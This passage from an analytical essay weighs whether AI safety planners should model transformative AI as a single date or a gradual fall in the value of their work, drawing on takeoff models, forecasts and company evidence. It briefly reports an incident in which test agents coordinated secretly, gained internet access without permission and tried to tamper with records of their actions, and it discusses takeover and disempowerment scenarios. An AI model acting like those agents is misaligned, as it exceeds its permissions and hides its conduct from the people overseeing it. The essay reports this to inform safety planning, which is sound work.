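A steady project produces its benefit in year *s* only if AI has not arrived by then, so the expected benefit in that year is *b* × P(*T* > *s*). Adding up the years from *L* onwards gives *b* × ∫ P(*T* > *s*) *ds*. This is both the cutoff formula for steady projects and the value-curve formula with P(*T* > *s*) in place of *w*(*s*). Each project therefore has the same expected value whether the value of safety work falls linearly or the arrival date is evenly spread. The 2032 project, for example, has a 25% chance of being too late and a 75% chance of being useful for three years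 on average, so its expected value is again 2.25.

The correspondence holds for other curves too. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) considers discount curves, which describe how much less later rewards count. It interprets any such curve that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the probability that a reward is still available. The curve then implies a hazard rate, the yearly chance that the reward stops being available, given that it has been available until then. For the linear fall, the hazard rate is one divided by the years remaining, so it climbs from 12.5% a year in 2030 to 50% a year in 2036.

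A constant hazard rate produces an exponential curve. If the rate is constant but unknown, Schultheis and colleagues show that the average curve can take a hyperbolic form,

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *t*/*β*)^*α*,

where *α* and *β* describe the person's beliefs about the rate. Her expected hazard rate is *α*/(*β* + *t*), which declines because each year without an arrival is evidence that the risk was low all along. Take *α* = 2 and *β* = 40. She starts with an expected hazard of 5% a year, and after 20 uneventful years she expects 3.3%. A steady project that matures today is worth 40 years of benefit to her, compared with 20 years to someone who is sure the hazard is 5%. If *α* is 1 or less, the area is infinite. A planner with such beliefs has to make the project's usefulness fade for other reasons, or she will get an absurd answer.

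In 2029, a planner who expects AI to arrive suddenly and one who expects the value of safety work to fall gradually would agree on the value of a project maturing in 2034, but their estimates can differ as time passes. If AI has not arrived by 2034, the first planner divides the value under the remaining four years of the curve by the 50% chance of getting that far without it, so the project is worth two years. The second planner has seen half the value disappear, so the same project is worth one year.

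Making decisions along the way doesn't by itself break the equivalence. *Multiple Stopping and Exercise Boundaries for American Put Options* (2026) considers a put option, which is a right to sell an asset at a fixed price. The holder can use the right several times, with a compulsory wait between uses, but the contract may vanish at a random moment. Whatever rule the holder follows for when to sell, the expected payoff at each moment is the ordinary payoff multiplied by the chance that the contract has survived until then.

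That proof assumes that the random end is independent of the asset's price and that the holder can't see it coming. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. A fire alarm like Cook and Corlouer's would let a funder see the end coming. Some safety work is meant to influence when companies build more powerful systems, which would make the end depend on the planner's own choices.

### How much a planner gains if the date is already uncertain

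Few planners are sure of the year, and someone who already uses a probability distribution gains little by stretching the transition as well. Let *f*(*L*) be the yearly probability that the middle of the transition falls around year *L*. A project gains from the stretching only if the middle comes within *D*/2 years of the date when it matures. Adding up the gains derived above over the whole length of the fall gives *D*²/24, so the expected gain is about

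*f*(*L*) × *D*²/24.

With a fall of eight years and a yearly probability of 5%, the gain is 0.13 years of full benefit, or about seven weeks.

Suppose the middle of the transition is equally likely to come at any time between 2028 and 2048. A project that matures in 2036 is then worth 3.6 years if arrival is sudden and 3.73 years if the value of safety work declines over eight years, a difference of less than 4%. Doubling the decline to sixteen years would quadruple the added value, to 0.53 years, because the formula squares the length of the decline. The formula assumes that the yearly probability is roughly constant over the *D* years around *L*, so it is less accurate for a sharply peaked forecast like Kokotajlo's. For declines of other shapes, the planner can read the curve as the probability that AI has not yet arrived and replace *D*²/24 with half the variance of the arrival date.

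By this measure, Ord loses little by using a cutoff when he values a book. He spreads the date over many decades, so replacing the cutoff at each possible date with a decline over several years would barely change his result. But this assumes that the threshold he forecasts lies near the middle of that decline.

### Putting the date in the wrong place

A forecast year marks a milestone that could come anywhere in the decline. Suppose the value of safety work falls from 2030 to 2038, as in the example, and a planner uses a forecast year as a cutoff. If the forecast was for the first large effects, she uses 2030 and values the 2029 project at 1 year. If it was for the middle of the fall, she uses 2034 and gets 5 years, which is the right answer. If it was for when most of the effects had occurred, she uses 2038 and gets 9 years. For the project that matures in 2036, a 2038 cutoff gives 2 years,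 eight times the right answer of 0.25.

If a project matures before the cutoff, each year of error in the date changes its estimated value by a full year. But treating a gradual decline as a single cutoff causes no error if the project matures before the decline begins. A four-year error would require a 32-year decline and a project that matures exactly at its midpoint.

Uncertainty about the date only slightly reduces the error from mistaking which part of the transition it marks. If the planner who thinks every year from 2028 to 2048 is equally likely was really forecasting the start of an eight-year fall, the middle of the fall comes between 2032 and 2052, four years later than she assumed. The project that matures in 2036 is then worth 6.53 years rather than 3.6. Her mistake makes her undervalue the project by 2.93 years, more than twenty times the error from treating the transition as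 a moment.

Mistakes of this size are easy to make with published forecasts. The Metaculus medians for "weakly general" AI and for the "first general AI system" are more than three years apart, so a planner who used one in place of the other could misjudge an early project by more than three years of benefit. She would do better to spend an afternoon finding out what the forecast event means for her work than to refine her estimate of how fast the value of safety work declines.

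### Curves that rise before they fall

The value of safety work need not fall from the start of a gradual transition, since officials may become more willing to listen and the danger may grow. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) uses "safety tax" to mean the amount people have to invest in safety to stay safe as AI improves. He thinks this tax will be low for early AGI, highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent AI, and lower again for AI far beyond that.

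He puts the start low because he thinks systems about as clever as humans would find it hard to build an independent base of power or secretly become a leading AI laboratory. They might instead hide inside an existing laboratory and steer its work, but its staff could look for signs of this, and the laboratory would control the hardware. At the other end, he expects earlier AI systems to have worked out much of the theory of supervising stronger ones, and people to agree more about which methods are dangerous, making it easier to coordinate.

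In between, AI might speed up research on capabilities much more than research on safety. Developers can measure gains in capability more easily than gains in safety, and research with a clear measure is easier to automate. Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture. He also wants work on early AGI to continue, because nobody can deal with that period later.

Suppose the value of a unit of safety work doubles in 2030, stays at that level until 2034, and then falls in a straight line to zero in 2038. Measured in years of work at the 2029 value, the 2029 project gets 1 from its first year, 8 from the next four and 4 from the years of decline, for a total of 13. If the value climbed steadily to double between 2030 and 2034 instead of jumping, the total would be 11. A planner who assumed constant value until a single arrival date would have to set that date in 2042 to get 13,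 four years after safety work had lost all its value.

A high safety tax doesn't guarantee such a curve, though. The tax measures how much safety work the world needs in total, but the value of one more person's work also depends on how much others are doing. If AI systems were doing most safety research at the most dangerous moment, another human researcher might add very little. Political work might lose less of its value, and Cotton-Barratt wants more of it now to prepare countries and companies to coordinate when the tax is high.

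### Curves that fall early

The value of safety work may also fall before most people would say that AI had arrived. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people planning careers should care about the point of no return, when those trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. He thinks this point might come years before familiar milestones such as the world economy doubling in four years, and he says that influence could fade over several years rather than in a single day.

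If the value of safety work falls in a straight line from 2027 to zero in 2031, the project that matures in 2029 is worth only half a year of full benefit, because the value has already halved by then and reaches zero two years later. The table gives the values of steady projects under each assumed curve, in years of full benefit.

| Project matures in | Sudden arrival in 2034 | Linear fall, 2030–2038 | Double value from 2030, zero by 2038 | Linear fall, 2027–2031 |
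|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| 2029 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 0.5 |
| 2032 | 2 | 2.25 | 8 | 0 |
| 2034 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Most people use these values to choose between projects. A project that matures in 2029 is a better choice than one that matures in 2027 if it does at least 1.4 times as much good per year, whether transformative AI arrives suddenly or the value of safety work falls linearly from 2030. If that value doubles, 1.15 times as much is enough. If it falls from 2027, the later project has to do four times as much good per year.

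A planner who is unsure which curve is right can average them, because a project's value is the area under the curve. If she thinks the fall from 2030, the doubling and the fall from 2027 are equally likely, the 2029 project is worth 6.2 years. That is more than the 5 years she would get from the 2034 date, even though the project is almost worthless under one of the three curves.

### Different work, different curves

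How the value of safety work declines also depends on the type of work. *Which questions can't we punt?* is about strategy research, which tries to work out what decisions people will face as AI develops and how they should make them. It argues that AI assistance and greater public attention will eventually give humanity far more capacity for this research. Research done today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps people before that point or makes the AI assistance better or earlier. The essay's "eyeballed guess" is that capacity will be 100 times greater in about 5 years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

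We can turn that guess into a curve by assuming that capacity grows at a constant rate, about 2.5 times a year, and that the value of a unit of work falls in the same proportion. A steady programme of strategy research that matures today would then be worth about 1.1 years of full benefit. A programme that matures in three years would be worth 0.07 years, or less than four weeks. If the value instead stayed constant until a cutoff in five years, the second programme would be worth 2 years. If it fell linearly to zero over the five years, the programme would be worth 0.4 years. The cutoff would be nearly right if the extra capacity came all at once at the end.

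That steep fall applies only to questions that the extra capacity will reach in time. If that capacity has an even chance of coming too late for a question, perhaps because AI gets good at engineering long before it gets good at strategy, research on that question today keeps about half its value. According to the essay, work on basic concepts should also keep its value longer, since AI may learn to do research within existing ideas before it can devise better ones.

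Some safety work loses value every year even if transformative AI hasn't arrived. Writing for Forethought, Ord points out that the world of 2035 could differ greatly from today's. Other companies might lead in AI, unemployment might be in double digits, and export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. He is therefore less keen on plans tailored to present conditions if transformative AI takes longer to arrive. A detailed proposal for the current chip export rules may be out of date by 2030, though the person who wrote it could use what they learned about governance on the next problem.

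### When the curve depends on the date

All these curves give a unit of work done in a given year the same value no matter when the transition comes. That may be wrong, because the amount of other work people have done by then depends on the date. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, but acknowledges that the timing of AI is "something of a continuum" and his cutoff "somewhat arbitrary".

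He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or more. In that case the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so an extra unit of work is worth 1/*x* when the total is *x*. The value of work on the early scenario relative to the late one is then the product of three ratios:

[*p*(soon)/*p*(later)] × [*n*(soon)/*n*(later)] × [*r*(later)/*r*(soon)].

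Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how well today's work fits the eventual problem, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive before people need a solution. Researchers at the institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. By these estimates, early AI was less than a quarter as likely, but work aimed at it was about three times as valuable because few others would have time to help.

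He also tried a second model, in which work today attracts more work in future. With the median estimates, work on the late scenario was about 50% more valuable than work on the early one. Estimates of *r*(later)/*r*(soon) ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians fixed, these extremes made early-scenario work worth from about half to ten times as much as late-scenario work. A planner who used one curve for both scenarios would miss this difference, and that mistake could matter far more than how steeply the curve falls.

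Forethought's rough research note on leverage, from January 2026, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In its estimate, a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by as much as 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do equal good. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly do so, but donors would probably have more effect if AI comes later, when they have more time to spend large sums well.

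If a unit of safety work is worth more when the transition comes early, a planner can no longer represent an uncertain date with a single curve in which the value of work falls gradually. She needs a separate curve for each possible date, weighted by that date's probability and by what is at stake.

### What expected value leaves out

A gradual fall in value and an uncertain arrival date can give a project the same expected value but different risks. In the example, the 2032 project is certain to deliver 2.25 years under the linear fall. If transformative AI instead arrives suddenly at an unknown time between 2030 and 2038, the project could deliver anywhere from zero to six years, with a standard deviation of about two. A funder can't reduce that risk by supporting many such projects, because an early arrival would ruin all of them at once.

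Lower risk is usually welcome, but whether it helps depends on what the project has to achieve. Suppose a new regulator needs the equivalent of two full years of work before it does any good. If it starts in 2032, it is certain to succeed under the linear fall but has only a 50% chance under the sudden arrival. If it needs the equivalent of three full years, it cannot succeed under the linear fall but has a 37.5% chance under the sudden arrival.

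Forethought expects institutions to respond better to a slow takeoff because they notice problems before they need the solutions, and because they can use AI systems under human control to help find them. The effect should be strongest for dangers that almost everyone wants to avoid, such as pandemics. A single project might gain less than the world does, because if governments react to early signs of danger by spending heavily on safety, the risk falls but one more small organisation makes less difference.

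A gradual fall may also let people change their plans partway through. Suppose an eight-year fall is equally likely to begin in 2030 or 2040, and a researcher starts a project that will mature in 2034. The project will be worth 1 year of full benefit if the fall begins in 2030 and 10 years if it begins in 2040, an average of 5.5. If arrival were instead sudden and without warning, at the midpoint of either fall (2034 or 2044), the average would be 5.

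Now suppose that once the fall begins, governments offer her work that she can start immediately, but in which she does half as much good per year. If she notices the fall in 2031, she can drop the project and get 1.5 years instead of 1, which raises her average to about 5.8. But a slow change is hard to recognise early, and she gains only if she switches by spring 2032, when safety work still has about 70% of its original value and many of her colleagues may not yet agree that anything has changed.

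## When one date is the right model: points of no return and fast transitions

The strongest argument for planning around a single date is that people may have no chance to change their plans during a transition. They could lose most of their influence over AI before the world looks very different, or the transition could be over before any project they started in response produced results.

### Losing influence before AI takes over

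Kokotajlo wrote his essay on the point of no return because people who asked how much time they had usually meant the time until AI systems held firm political control of the world, and by then it could already be too late to prevent it. He quotes Ord, who argues for focusing on the period when people can still act. Ord's example is climate change, whose effects come long after the actions that cause them.

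In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals people want). Other groups will soon build their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger, so they will release an unaligned agent that can only be opposed with another unaligned agent. The outcome is already settled, even if the agent needs years to conquer the world.

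His second example involves no superhuman agent. Weak, narrow AI systems spread through the economy and start a slow takeoff, while capabilities improve much faster than safety methods. Companies make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep AI systems out of positions of power. People who worry about the risk wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

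In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Powerful factions with more money and data have better persuasion tools than anyone else, and politics becomes so tribal that no government or AI project takes the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the people trying to reduce AI risk might also fall apart as a community or become worse at finding the truth.

Of the three examples, the contained agent comes closest to giving an exact date. Influence runs out when the rivals can finish their agents sooner than anyone can persuade them to stop. Even that date would vary from person to person, because someone who already advised the rivals' leaders might need a month to persuade them and a stranger might need two years. In the economic example, political opposition would grow along with profits, and in the persuasion example people might recognise the point of no return only years after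 passing it. Kokotajlo's date is more useful to a planner than the date of AGI, but it is much harder to observe.

He adds that if influence fades gradually, it may already have begun to fade. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system plotting to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over more of that work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and voting and consumer choice have less effect. Losses in one area also cause losses in others, because economic power shapes politics and culture.

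On their account, most influence may not disappear on any single day, but there would still be a last day on which people could have reversed the process, and nobody could be confident of recognising it. For this kind of danger, a value curve that starts falling early describes a planner's position better than a single date does.

### How AI research could speed itself up

The other argument for a single date is that AI could shorten the transition. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

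The argument is that AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as current systems. Twenty million copies of one model might also duplicate much of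 each other's work.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Leaving out a constant, Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, *A*, as

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*.

Here *E* is research labour, *λ* is how strongly progress responds to more labour, and *β* is how much harder each advance becomes as software improves. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if *λ* is larger than *β*, but progress slows down if *λ* is smaller.

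Averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI research gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The 17 months depend heavily on the gap between *λ* and *β*, which is 0.39. If it were 0.1, the same formula would give about five years, and if it were zero, progress would never speed up. The data do not rule out any of these cases, since the 90% interval for the ratio *λ*/*β* extends below 1 in two of the three research areas. Chan and colleagues note that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware.

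Other limits could slow the loop. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they have to. A few tasks that AI can't do could also hold back everything else.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord uses "generation time" for the time needed to go from one AI system to its improved successor. Most models of this improvement loop treat improvement as continuous, and in many of them AI capability reaches infinity on a finite date. Hardly anyone expects that to happen literally, but the models do suggest a very sudden rise. Ord shows that capability can't reach infinity on a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. With a fixed generation time, progress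 could still grow faster than exponentially, but capability would stay finite at every date.

In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling would take 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, companies would have to get several doublings out of each training run, keep improving finished models without retraining them, or find ways to train models much faster. Chan and colleagues think the last two are possible but don't know how much either could help.

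The transition could be abrupt even with a minimum generation time. If each round took three months and brought a bigger improvement than the last, progress would come in a few large jumps, with little chance to learn from moderately powerful systems in between. Ord also points out that these models mostly count additional AI researchers and leave out gains in their intelligence, which could make the real loop stronger. He considers an explosion credible but thinks it probably won't happen.

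### Evidence from inside the companies

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude "leads" work when AI completes it with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even so, for much of 2026 the company denied that AI had doubled the pace of its progress, and it later said only that it expected AI to do so.

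METR came closer to saying that the doubling had happened in its report of 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so almost nobody outside can check the estimate.

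A doubled pace is a large change, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If the pace doubled once and then stayed constant, eight years of AI advances would take four. For an explosion, each improvement would also have to produce enough extra research to make the next one come faster.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI companies are to that condition. They are economists and AI researchers from METR and several universities, and they ask when progress would accelerate even if companies added no more people or computing power. In their model, this happens when the product of three effects is greater than 1:

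- how much extra research effort improves algorithms,
- how much more capable AI increases research effort,
- how much better algorithms increase AI capability.

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's general index, and put the first effect at about 1 and the last at about 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, one extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by these estimates the loop would have sustained itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

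Cunningham and colleagues think the real gain has been smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since said that AI makes them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold increase would be only 9% per point, while a gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive over the same period.

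This average covers more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. When researchers and Claude models chose next steps in AI research, the models released in 2025 beat the people half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons in April 2026. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But that would also mean research inputs may have grown faster than their calculation assumes. If effective inputs had grown ninefold a year instead of threefold, with the same progress in algorithms, the required gain would double to about 31% per point.

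Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from records of real work that AI is much less capable than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of internal research task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted, and the gap widened. This evidence bears on the feedback argument because companies can speed up research only by completing the messy tasks it involves. But Naam's comparison relies mostly on OpenAI, since Anthropic has not published data of the same quality, and METR found its doubling at Anthropic.

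Company leaders have begun to speak as if the loop has started. In October 2026, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to get onto a "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI), according to therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, *2027*. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases. These statements are weak evidence of how strong the loop is, because investors like to hear them and a loop can speed up work without sustaining itself.

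Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's report. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, predicted that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. thezvi thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass a point of no return in 2027. Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

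### How long the rise might take

People who estimate the length of takeoff often measure it between different events. The scenario *AI 2027* describes a takeoff to superintelligence of about a year. It draws on AI researchers' answers about how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ai 2027*, and the scenario projects how such gains would compound.

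The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates the milestones more carefully. In it, an "automated coder" can do all coding, while superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In December 2025 the group forecast the automated coder about three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. That change could move the start of a takeoff by years without changing its length, so a planner needs both the date of the automated coder and the time from then to superintelligence.

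Economic effects take longer. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant university graduate. It might be the best applicant for an entry-level job in any field, but it wouldn't be ready to run Apple, because it would lack experience of the company and the trust of the people in it. He guesses that reaching senior-level performance could take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten the delay by pooling what they learned, but they couldn't gain experience of events that hadn't happened yet.

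| Estimate from | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Start of takeoff | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | Progress is ten times as fast | About 17 months |
| Ord | Superintelligence | AI performs at a senior level | 6 months to 20 years |
| AI Snake Oil | Advances in AI | Main economic effects | Decades |

The estimates are consistent with one another. AI could go from automating research to superintelligence within two years, while hospitals and law firms took another twenty to change how they worked. In that case, a single date would be roughly right for a planner worried about losing control of AI, but not for one worried about mass unemployment.

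A fast rise might also involve many separate changes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, says that if AI progress keeps accelerating after AGI, we should perhaps expect a series of transformative changes across science and technology, not one step change when AGI appears. It also notes that accelerating growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve and eventually slows, though nobody knows when the slowing would begin. But someone trying to prevent a loss of control would care most about the last change that people could still influence, even if dozens more followed it.

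### Whether capability brings power

All the arguments for a critical date assume that AI systems become dangerous when they reach some level of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI Snake Oil* that this confuses capability with power. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the world outside the system, which depends on what people allow the system to do.

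Narayanan and Kapoor use Dario Amodei's description of powerful AI as an example. Amodei says such a system could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, which are capabilities. He also says it could act on the internet, order materials and direct experiments, but a system can do these things only if people give it access to the internet, a budget and a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep AI as a tool under human oversight however capable it becomes, so no level of capability is a point at which humanity must lose control. They expect companies to have strong business reasons to maintain oversight, as makers of self-driving cars have had, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

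One answer is that many people will make these choices separately and in competition. Suppose a company insists that its researchers check every change an AI system proposes for its successor. If a rival drops the checks and moves three times as fast, the careful company has to drop them too or fall behind. Chan and colleagues think automating research would bring a major competitive advantage, and they expect pressure to race. Self-driving cars may also be a poor guide, because a maker whose car injures someone pays much of the cost itself, whereas everyone might suffer if one company lost control of an AI system.

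AI systems may also gain power that nobody meant to give them. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI told about 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the test environment was badly designed and that people can design better ones. But people would have to do so before more capable agents found the next gap, and a fast feedback loop would leave them less time.

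A related disagreement concerns how much a lead matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI knowledge spreads quickly between countries and that a lead of a few months matters little in an economic contest that lasts decades. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between a leader and a rival who is only months behind. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. That could tempt a leader to give its systems more power to stay ahead, and a rival to do the same to catch up.

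The distinction between capability and power still gives a planner a different event to watch. If people lose control partly by handing it over, the important date is when companies and governments let AI systems act without meaningful supervision, which could be well after the systems first became capable of acting alone. Anthropic's 26% is informative because it measures how much research people have already delegated, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. Delegation may proceed one task at a time over many years, or a company that fears losing its lead may hand over most of its research within months.

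Narayanan and Kapoor doubt recursive self-improvement, but they accept that if they are wrong, some of its effects could be sudden even if most people adopted AI slowly. Their main disagreement with Chan and colleagues is therefore about how likely recursive self-improvement is to take off.

### When a single date is close enough

A single date is a fair approximation when the transition is short compared with a project's payoff lag or with the planner's uncertainty about when the transition will start. The date must also mark the loss of influence.

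Whether a single date is the right model depends partly on how long an investment takes to pay off. If the transition takes 17 months, someone who begins a five-year doctorate at the first clear sign of it will finish more than three years too late. For the doctorate to pay off in time, she has to start before the transition, so she can plan as if it happened in a single day. A 12-week fellowship that leads to a job within a few months could still pay off during the same transition. Its organisers would lose something by treating the transition as a single date, because they could recruit people for the work that was most urgent by then. If the transition took 15 years, even a doctorate begun after it started could pay off before it ended.

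Uncertainty about timing can make a single date good enough even when the transition is longer. Suppose the middle of the transition is equally likely to fall at any time from 2028 to 2048, and a report will be ready in 2036. A 17-month transition has only about a 7% chance of being under way when the report appears. Otherwise, the report comes before or after the transition, and a single date at the middle gives the right answer. With an eight-year transition, the chance rises to 40%, and the planner needs to know how much a report is worth during the transition.

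A misplaced date distorts a planner's estimates as much in a short transition as in a long one. If she uses the date of superintelligence, but people lost their influence two years earlier, she credits projects that mature before the loss with two extra years of benefit.

People may lose their influence at different times. In Kokotajlo's example of the contained agent, a technical researcher could still improve the agent's safety after it was too late for a diplomat to stop rivals from building their own. In the example where companies' profits create political opposition, a campaigner might lose her chance years before researchers lost theirs. Each can use a single date if their own influence will end quickly, but they shouldn't all use the same one.

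## When to invest in safety work if arrival is gradual

Someone choosing between recruiting students and doing research herself may only need to know which job should come first, not the year transformative AI will arrive. If the transition takes years, she can also change jobs partway through, provided she notices that it has begun.

### Work that should come early and work that can wait

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) described one effect that favours working late on threats to humanity's survival and four that favour working early. Ord called the effect that favours late work nearsightedness, because people see a danger less clearly the further away it is. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that another danger was more serious, that they should have worked on regulation, or that mainstream researchers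 would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

Researchers become less nearsighted about which safety work will be useful after particular events, such as a company building a system they can study. They can wait for such an event without knowing what year transformative AI will arrive, as long as some time remains between the event and the danger.

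Ord's reasons for working early are course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. Course setting means finding out whether a whole effort is heading in the wrong direction. A movement that trains specialists in one danger when it needs generalists wastes effort every year until somebody notices, so it is better to notice sooner, whatever the arrival date.

Self-improvement includes education, better management and political influence. Here the planner does need to know how long she will have to use what she gains. Suppose a course of study takes *n* years, in which she does no other useful work, and makes her more effective afterwards by a fraction *g*. If she has *T* useful years in total, studying is worthwhile when

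(1 + *g*)(*T* − *n*) > *T*, or *T* > *n*(1 + *g*)/*g*.

A two-year degree that makes her 40% more effective is worth taking only if she has more than 7 useful years, counting the two she spends studying. A five-year doctorate with the same effect requires more than 17.5. If she has only 12, the doctorate would have to make her 71% more effective. Her number of useful years, *T*, is the area under her value curve, so she can use a rough total without knowing when the curve reaches zero.

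Work on growth produces more work later. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building could lead to a hundred later hours, but that growth would level off once the people most easily interested had joined. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. A planner can decide when to switch from recruiting to direct work without knowing a final date. She needs only the rate of growth, which she can observe, and the yearly chance of arrival, which she still has to guess.

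Serial depth, the need to do some work in stages, is the effect for which planners most need a date. Builders, for example, have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. A research programme with four successive eighteen-month stages takes six years, so its planner has to count back from a date when people will need the results. Ord was least certain about this effect, because examples from business suggested a timescale of a couple of years at most.

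He also put dates on his ordering. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, and he concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after. Because he planned from the medians, his schedule made little provision for an early arrival. He did want some specialist research at the start, for reasons that apply whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. He wanted it to find out whether a risk was credible, win academic respect and keep a young movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

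### A date for each scenario

In a Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They ask in which scenario a person's work would do the most good, which they call leverage, leaving aside how likely each scenario is. The value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover is proportional to how good the future would be without a takeover. The value of improving that future, for instance by preventing coups that rely on AI, is proportional to the chance that humanity avoids a takeover.

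They judge that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if full automation comes in 2 to 10 years. They think work on the quality of the future has the most leverage if automation is at least 10 years away, mainly because they expect takeover to be less likely in that case.

Taylor and MacAskill multiply four probabilities, all of which assume no AI takeover, to estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Each cell gives Taylor's guess first and MacAskill's second.

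| Outcome | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people seizing nearly all resources doesn't happen | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
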